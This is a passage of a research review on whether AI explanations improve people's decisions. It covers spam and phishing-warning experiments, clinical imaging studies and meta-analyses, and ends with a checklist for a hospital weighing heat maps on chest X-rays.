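An earlier experiment did include an advice-only condition. Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Sage Advice?*, asked 200 crowd workers to judge whether each of 80 emails was spam. People saw the sender's name, the subject line and whether the email contained a link, attachment or photo, but not the message itself. They also saw a model's prediction for every email. For a fifth of the emails, the model's prediction appeared alone. For the rest, it came with a graph or table of SHAP scores for three or seven features, such as spelling errors or implied urgency.

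For some participants the model was right half the time, and for others 88% of the time. Smith, Acquesta and colleagues (2021), in *SAGE Intrusion Detection System*, reprint the experiment in full and give people's accuracy in each condition:

| What people saw | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 57% | 73% |
| Three features, graph | 57% | 74% |
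| Three features, table | 57% | 74% |
| Seven features, graph | 57% | 72% |
| Seven features, table | 58% | 74% |

The explanations had almost no effect. A rough calculation from the number of answers puts their average added effect within about 2 points of zero. This estimate is much more precise than most of the null results from specialists. People also seem to have barely read the explanations. On emails they judged correctly, they took about 3.8 seconds with the prediction alone and 4.2 seconds with the table of seven features.

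People agreed with the model on about three quarters of emails, whichever version they had. With the 50% model, the reported averages imply that they accepted about 81% of its right predictions and 67% of its wrong ones. Average trust ratings were also nearly the same, at 29.4 out of 40 for the 50% model and 29.2 for the other. Participants never learned whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to notice the difference in accuracy. Nyre-Yu and colleagues, who later studied the live malware classifier, summarise the result by saying that people often agreed with the AI regardless of what the explanation tool showed.

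One result suggests that the explanations did harm. When the 88% model mistook spam for a normal email, people caught the mistake most often with no explanation, and significantly less often with three of the four formats. The evidence is weak, because each person saw only one such email per format and this was one of many comparisons. But analysts in Microsoft's trial missed the same kind of error, and this result makes it more plausible that the rationales there contributed to those misses.

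To create wrong advice, the Microsoft team chose rationales that fitted the false verdict, while Stites and colleagues reversed the prediction but left the features and scores unchanged. In the latter study, an email labelled "not spam" might therefore come with features typical of spam, which should have helped an attentive reader catch the error. Neither method reproduces the explanations that would accompany a model's own mistakes.

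### Reasons in phishing warnings

Ordinary users mostly receive AI advice about suspicious emails as warnings, so the right comparison is between a generic warning and one that gives reasons.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, compared suspicious-email warnings with and without reasons at a large company. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees, who were doing their normal jobs and didn't know about the study. The study randomly assigned a third of them to see no warning on these emails, a third to see a short notice that the email looked suspicious, and a third to see a similar notice with a list of reasons, such as a link whose real destination differed from the one shown.

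| Warning | Clicks | Share of emails clicked (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 10.1% |
| Short | 1,427 | 3.6% |
| With reasons | 1,289 | 3.3% |

The short warning prevented most of the clicks. Lain and colleagues found no significant difference between the two warnings and conclude that more detail does not help. Their test compared all three groups together, which makes a small difference between two of them harder to detect. Comparing just the two warnings gives a p-value of about 0.007 if clicks are independent, and about 0.02 if each person's clicks are slightly correlated (an intraclass correlation of 0.05). Listing the reasons may therefore have prevented about a tenth of the clicks that the short warning did not. This benefit is small, but adding a list to a warning takes little effort.

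*Enhancing Phishing Defenses* (Greco, Desolda and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in an experiment with 900 people. The experiment varied whether warnings included an explanation and whether they appeared before or after people opened the email. According to *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?* (Cau, Desolda and colleagues, 2025), explanations cut the share of people clicking through from 20.8% with generic warnings to 11.8% (p = 0.032).

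The format of the warning could explain much of the difference between the two studies. The company's warning appeared above the email, where a busy employee could ignore it, while Greco and colleagues used a dialogue box that interrupted the user. Their participants were also trying out an email program for a study and had no work of their own to do.

Cau and colleagues then compared expert-written explanations with ones written by two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, in five groups of 150 people. They considered the benefit of explanations already established and left out a group with generic warnings, so their experiment can't add to the evidence for that benefit. They also reused the earlier experiment's results for expert-written explanations, so people were not randomly assigned to see either the experts' or the models' versions.

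Clicks did not differ significantly between Claude's explanations and the experts'. Cau and colleagues call this non-inferiority, but a non-significant difference alone can't establish that.

Their more useful finding is about false alarms, which were possible because each person also had one genuine email that could trigger a warning. Explanations that listed suspicious features were better at keeping people away from real phishing, while counterfactual explanations were better at helping people continue when the warning was wrong. A counterfactual explanation might say that the email would have seemed safe if the link's label had matched its destination. The company experiment couldn't detect this trade-off, because every email it put a warning on was phishing.

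Explaining a warning may also teach people to recognise phishing by themselves. Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh (2025), in *Explain, Don't Just Warn!*, showed half of 150 people Google's standard warning about dangerous websites. The other half saw a warning that listed up to four suspicious features and marked them on a screenshot of the site. Everyone then judged websites without warnings, and those who had seen the explained warnings identified phishing sites more accurately. Like explained hints in tutoring systems, these warnings also taught the subject, since a misspelt web address is a sign of phishing whichever program points it out.

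### Highlighting a claim the reader can check

PiMRef, a phishing detector, identifies the organisation an email's sender claims to be from, looks up that organisation's official email domains and compares them with the sender's address. If they don't match and the sender asks the reader to do something, it reports phishing. Its explanation, which a reader can easily verify, might be that the sender claims to be from a particular conference but uses an unofficial address.

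In *PiMRef*, Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on 20 students and researchers with computing backgrounds. Everyone judged the same ten emails, five of them phishing. The ten people in the control group saw the emails without AI help, and the other ten saw them with the claimed identity and requested action highlighted.

| | Raw emails | With PiMRef's explanations |
|---|---|---|
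| Correct judgements | 69% | 92% |
| Seconds per email | 50.2 | 36.7 |

The 23-point gain is convincing even with 20 people (95% confidence interval roughly 14 to 32 points), but it measures the benefit of the whole system over no AI. A group that saw only "phishing" or "not phishing" might have done just as well, particularly if the detector was right about all ten emails, which Liu and colleagues don't report. They also counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so anything that made participants more willing to choose an answer could have raised scores.

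The choice of emails also favoured the tool. All five phishing emails were fake invitations from conferences or journals, the kind of impersonation PiMRef is built to catch. The experiment included no emails from genuine accounts that an attacker had taken over. Such emails come from the official domain, so PiMRef would find no mismatch, and a reader who has learned to rely on that check might trust them more than someone who had never used the tool.

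## Combining the results across studies

Most of the experiments described so far were too small to detect an average-sized benefit from explanations. A meta-analysis pools their results, which gives a more precise estimate and shows how much the studies disagree. But it can't supply a comparison that the original experiments lacked. If none of them had an advice-only group, the pooled estimate would measure only the effect of the whole system, with advice and explanations together.

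### How a random-effects meta-analysis works

The first step is to put every result on the same scale, usually the standardised difference. The version called Hedges' *g* includes a small correction for samples of about 20 or fewer. The second step is to average the results, giving more weight to the more precise studies.

The simplest kind of average assumes that every study measures the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. That is hard to believe when one study is about poisonous mushrooms and another about loan applications. A random-effects model assumes instead that each study has its own true effect, and it estimates the average of those effects. Each study's weight is

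weight = 1 / (sampling variance + τ²)

The sampling variance is the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of people. τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the true effects, which the model estimates from how much more the results differ than chance would predict. Here are three invented studies:

| Study | People per group | Effect | Weight if all true effects were equal | Random-effects weight |
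|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.40 | 14% | 23% |
| B | 100 | −0.10 | 29% | 34% |
| C | 200 | 0.15 | 57% | 43% |

The random-effects average is 0.12. Adding the same τ² to every study's variance evens out the weights, so the largest study no longer dominates.

I² is the share of the variation among results that chance doesn't explain. To calculate it, we square each study's distance from the simple weighted average, divide by the study's sampling variance, and add these values up across studies. If the three studies differed only by chance, this total, called Q, should be about 2 (the number of studies minus one). Here it is 4.46, so I² is (4.46 − 2) / 4.46, or 55%.

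I² is the share of the variation in study results that comes from differences in the true effects, so it can be high even when those differences are small, if the studies are very large. A prediction interval is more useful to someone planning a system because it estimates the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting would probably fall. The confidence interval covers only the average effect and is usually much narrower.

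### The first attempt

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) conducted a meta-analysis of whether explainable AI helps people make decisions. They found 393 articles and could pool nine. People given explained advice did better than unaided people by 0.59 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.79). Their estimated advantage over people given advice alone was 0.07 standard deviations (−0.15 to 0.30), based on 11 comparisons and 999 observations.

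I² for the second comparison was 57%, and the prediction interval ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so a new system's explanations could plausibly make performance much worse, improve it a lot, or have no effect.

Schemmer and colleagues also counted confidence scores as explanations. For example, one group in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Schemmer and colleagues treated this as an explanation group, but this report would call it an advice-only group.

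### The 2026 meta-analysis

Haag pooled three times as many articles (33 studies from 27 reports) and counted confidence scores as part of the advice. The last column below is based on the assumption that individual people's scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, as the radiologists' scores did in the language-model trial.

| Explained advice compared with | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | I² | Gain in points |
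|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support (about 4,589 people) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% | 6.2 |
| Advice alone (7,706 people) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% | 1.1 |

A gain of 1.1 points means about one more correct decision in every 90. The estimate is hardly different from the 0.07 that Schemmer and colleagues found, but with more data it is statistically significant (p = 0.02).

The number of points that an effect size *g* represents depends on the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 8 points, a *g* of 0.09 is a gain of 0.7 points, and if it is 16, the gain is 1.4 points. Scores usually vary more when each person judges only a few cases, so the same *g* can represent different gains in different experiments.

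The AI's advice probably accounts for most of the 0.52 gain, as Haag concludes. Subtracting 0.09 from 0.52 leaves 0.43, but this is not a reliable estimate of the advice's effect because the two figures come largely from different experiments. Only six of the 27 reports compared explained advice with both no support and advice alone.

Haag doesn't give a prediction interval. If all 68 comparisons were about the same size, I² and the confidence interval imply a rough one of −0.35 to 0.53, or from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 6. Removing the five most unusual estimates leaves the average at 0.10 but cuts I² to 15%, which would narrow the range to about −0.1 to 0.3. Haag takes this to mean that a few conditions cause most of the disagreement. That may be right, but removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more consistent, and about three of 68 estimates would be that unusual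 by chance.

The lower end of the confidence interval, 0.01, is close enough to zero for small problems in the analysis to matter. Many of the 68 comparisons come from the same experiments and so share a task, an AI and a control group. Haag divided up the control groups to avoid counting the same people repeatedly, but this doesn't account for the shared tasks and AIs, so the true uncertainty may be larger. One comparison, from an income-prediction paper by Zhang and colleagues, uses an advice-only group from one experiment and an explanation group from another, so participants weren't randomly assigned between the two groups.

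### Larger effects in weaker studies

Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that its design, conduct or reporting distorted the result. Seventeen studies had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Studies often left out information about how researchers assigned people to groups, or excluded eligible participants after assignment.

| Risk of bias | Added effect of the explanation (*g*) | p | Gain in points |
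|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| High | 0.28 | < 0.01 | 3.4 |

The differences among the three are statistically significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect is 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) and is no longer significant. Because the estimate barely changes, excluding them weakens the evidence for a tiny benefit but does not provide evidence of no benefit.

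The pattern depends mainly on four studies. They may overestimate the effect, or they may have happened to test more helpful explanations or easier tasks. The gain over unaided people didn't show the same pattern. It was 0.62 in studies at low risk of bias and 0.37 in those with some concerns, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.31). Even so, the low-risk estimate of 0.05 is the best one to plan with. Given its confidence interval (−0.04 to 0.14), an average gain of more than about 2 points is unlikely at the standard deviation used here.

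Journals may prefer to publish positive results, which could also inflate a pooled effect. Haag tested whether smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign of selective publication, and found no indication that they did (p = 0.52).

### No clear winner among types of explanation

| Type | Added effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
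| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Feature attribution is the only type of explanation with a significant effect, but the three types don't differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49). The intervals for the other two include effects nearly twice as large as feature attribution's, so these results don't show that the types are equally good either.

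The categories are also broad. Haag grouped counterfactuals with rules that are sufficient to produce a prediction, like those Alufaisan and colleagues tested, while describing the two as logical opposites. A counterfactual shows the user what would change the prediction, while a sufficient rule shows what would leave it unchanged. If only one type helps, the group average would hide that.

Haag argues that the effect of an explanation depends on how well it fits the task. This agrees with the finding that heat maps helped factory workers spot defects, a task that mostly involves finding the right location, but did little for neurosurgeons grading tumours. The meta-analysis doesn't test the idea, because it didn't rate how well the explanations in each study fitted the task.

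### What the pool leaves out

Haag found 235 reports that measured how well people performed a task with one of the chosen types of explanation, but pooled only 27 of them.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| No unaided or advice-only control group | 82 |
| Unsuitable design, such as the same people under several conditions | 47 |
| No objective right-or-wrong decisions | 37 |
| Explanation not shown during the task | 19 |
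| People had to predict the AI's output | 15 |
| Standard deviation unavailable | 8 |
| Included | 27 |

More than a third of the studies had neither of the control groups needed to measure a benefit. The other exclusions are mostly sensible too, but they remove much of the evidence on the three fields covered here.

Leaving out within-subjects designs removes many clinician reader studies, because specialists are scarce and researchers tend to test each one more than once. The experiments on neurosurgeons, dermatologists and fetal-age estimates all used this design. Such studies are also hard to add because their effect sizes may be calculated differently from those in between-subjects studies. Chanda and colleagues report an effect of 0.29 for dermatologists, three times the pooled average, after dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the changes in people's scores. Dividing by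 the standard deviation of the scores themselves, as in a between-subjects study, gives roughly 0.24.

The pool includes only studies of right-or-wrong decisions, which excludes insulin doses measured in units, fetal ages measured in days and most learning tests. A learning experiment can also be excluded because the explanation comes after the task, to help with the next one. The pool includes the bee experiment by Chiaburu and colleagues, but it uses the results for how well people identified bees while the AI was helping, not what they had learned afterwards.

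The remaining tasks include judging loan applications, fake hotel reviews, toxic comments, dog breeds and rotten strawberries. Two reports have medical tasks, one on neurological disorders and one on insulin doses. Haag describes only one study as testing a medical population. None of the 27 reports concerns security alerts or students' learning. The chosen types of explanation did not include written rationales from language models.

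The pool also lacks two randomised experiments that found large gains, one by Senoner and colleagues on radiologists and one by Lai and Tan on hotel reviews. Adding them would probably change the average little, since it stays between 0.08 and 0.10 when any single study is removed.

### Reviews of medical imaging

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* covers the clinician studies that Haag's pool mostly excludes. It includes 51 studies, with a median of only 10 clinicians each. Twenty asked clinicians to rate explanations without comparing them with anything. The reviewers rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 moderate and eight low, although these counts add up to 52 rather than 51.

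Any study with fewer than 10 clinicians automatically received a high-risk rating. A small sample makes a result imprecise but doesn't push it in a particular direction, so the rating mixes imprecision with bias. The ratings also missed other problems. The eight studies rated low-risk included the breast-imaging experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, in which every clinician saw the conditions in the same order, and a study that tested 118 people who weren't medical experts.

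The reviewers counted results instead of pooling them. Of 34 studies that measured effects on clinicians' decisions, 23 found positive effects, six found mixed effects, four found no effect and one found a negative effect. The count makes explanations look more useful than they are, because some of the positive studies compared explained advice with no AI. The neurosurgeon study is one of the 23, although nearly all of its gain came from the AI's grade rather than the heat map.

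Studies of safety were less encouraging. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two had positive results, and both tested explanations designed for that purpose. In one of the two negative studies, the researchers deliberately included cases with wrong AI answers, and clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 86% of those cases.

In one of the low-risk studies, doctors received AI predictions with heat maps during real work in an emergency department and didn't change their diagnoses. Such tests are rare. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covers 20 studies of AI for bedside scans, none of which examined whether explanations influenced clinicians' decisions.

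### Larger pools that answer a different question

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and set the benchmark for later work. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23).

The same team has since automated this process with AI agents that find papers, extract their results and update the analysis as new work appears (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). The October 2026 version covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35). The gain over people alone was larger when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

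That last finding doesn't measure what explanations add to advice, so it is weaker evidence for them than it may seem. The analysis measures every gain against the performance of unaided people. It then compares the gains in experiments that had explanations with the gains in other experiments, which may have had different tasks, participants and AI systems.

Suppose AI raises performance by 0.7 on decision tasks and 0.4 on writing tasks, with or without explanations. If decision tasks make up 80% of the experiments with explanations and 30% of those without, the average gains will be 0.64 and 0.49. Explanations will appear to add 0.15 only because of the different mix of tasks. These figures are invented, but AutoAnalysis found that people gained more from AI when it outperformed them, and that it did so more often in decision tasks.

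Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. The automated extraction is a smaller concern. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* warns that AI tools sometimes omit outcomes or invent numbers, but a second AI model rechecked the figures from 30 of the papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Because the check covered only 30 papers, up to about one in ten papers could still contain such errors.

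Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back to the 2024 data to see whether it mattered if participants found out the right answers as they went along. They compared people using AI with the better of people alone and AI alone:

| | Effect (*g*) | 95% credible interval | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
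| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |

Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how far to trust the AI. This still needs testing, because none of the original experiments varied the feedback and only 24 results involved both explanations and feedback. In one counterexample, Alufaisan and colleagues told participants after every case whether they were right, and explanations still made no detectable improvement.

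### Judging whether a pooled result applies to a planned system

Take a hospital whose radiologists already see an AI's score for each chest X-ray, and which is considering adding heat maps.

1. **Choose the comparison that matches the decision.** The hospital already has the advice, so the relevant figure is 0.09. The 0.52 would be closer to what it needed if it were deciding whether to buy the whole system.
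2. **Count the pooled studies that resemble the plan.** Look for the same kind of user, task, explanation and outcome. No study in Haag's pool tested radiologists on X-rays, so its average is only a starting guess. The closest single experiments deserve more weight, and they disagree, with a gain of 4.7 points in one and about 0 in another.
3. **Start from the low-risk estimate.** Here that is 0.05.
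4. **Convert it into points.** Use the standard deviation of scores among the hospital's own radiologists, measured on as many cases as each would judge in a test. At 12 points, the expected gain is 0.6.
5. **Look at the range for a new setting.** The rough prediction interval runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 6. Even that may be too narrow for a hospital, because it describes settings like those in the pool.
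6. **Compare the AI's accuracy with that in the closest studies.** If an explanation mainly makes people follow the AI more, it will do more good with a more accurate AI. Haag couldn't test this, because most studies didn't report the relevant measures or were too alike. The hospital can use the earlier break-even calculation instead, if a similar experiment reports the figures it needs.
7. **Run a pilot with the advice alone.** Guo and colleagues recommend this as a way to choose explanations that supply what people are missing. If the radiologists already use the advice well, even a good explanation can add little.
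8. **Set the smallest gain worth having.** It should cover the cost of the software and the extra reading time. If that is 8 points, the hospital can reasonably drop the idea. If it is 2, the pooled results can't settle the matter, and the hospital needs a randomised comparison with its own radiologists, or with several hospitals' if it has too few.
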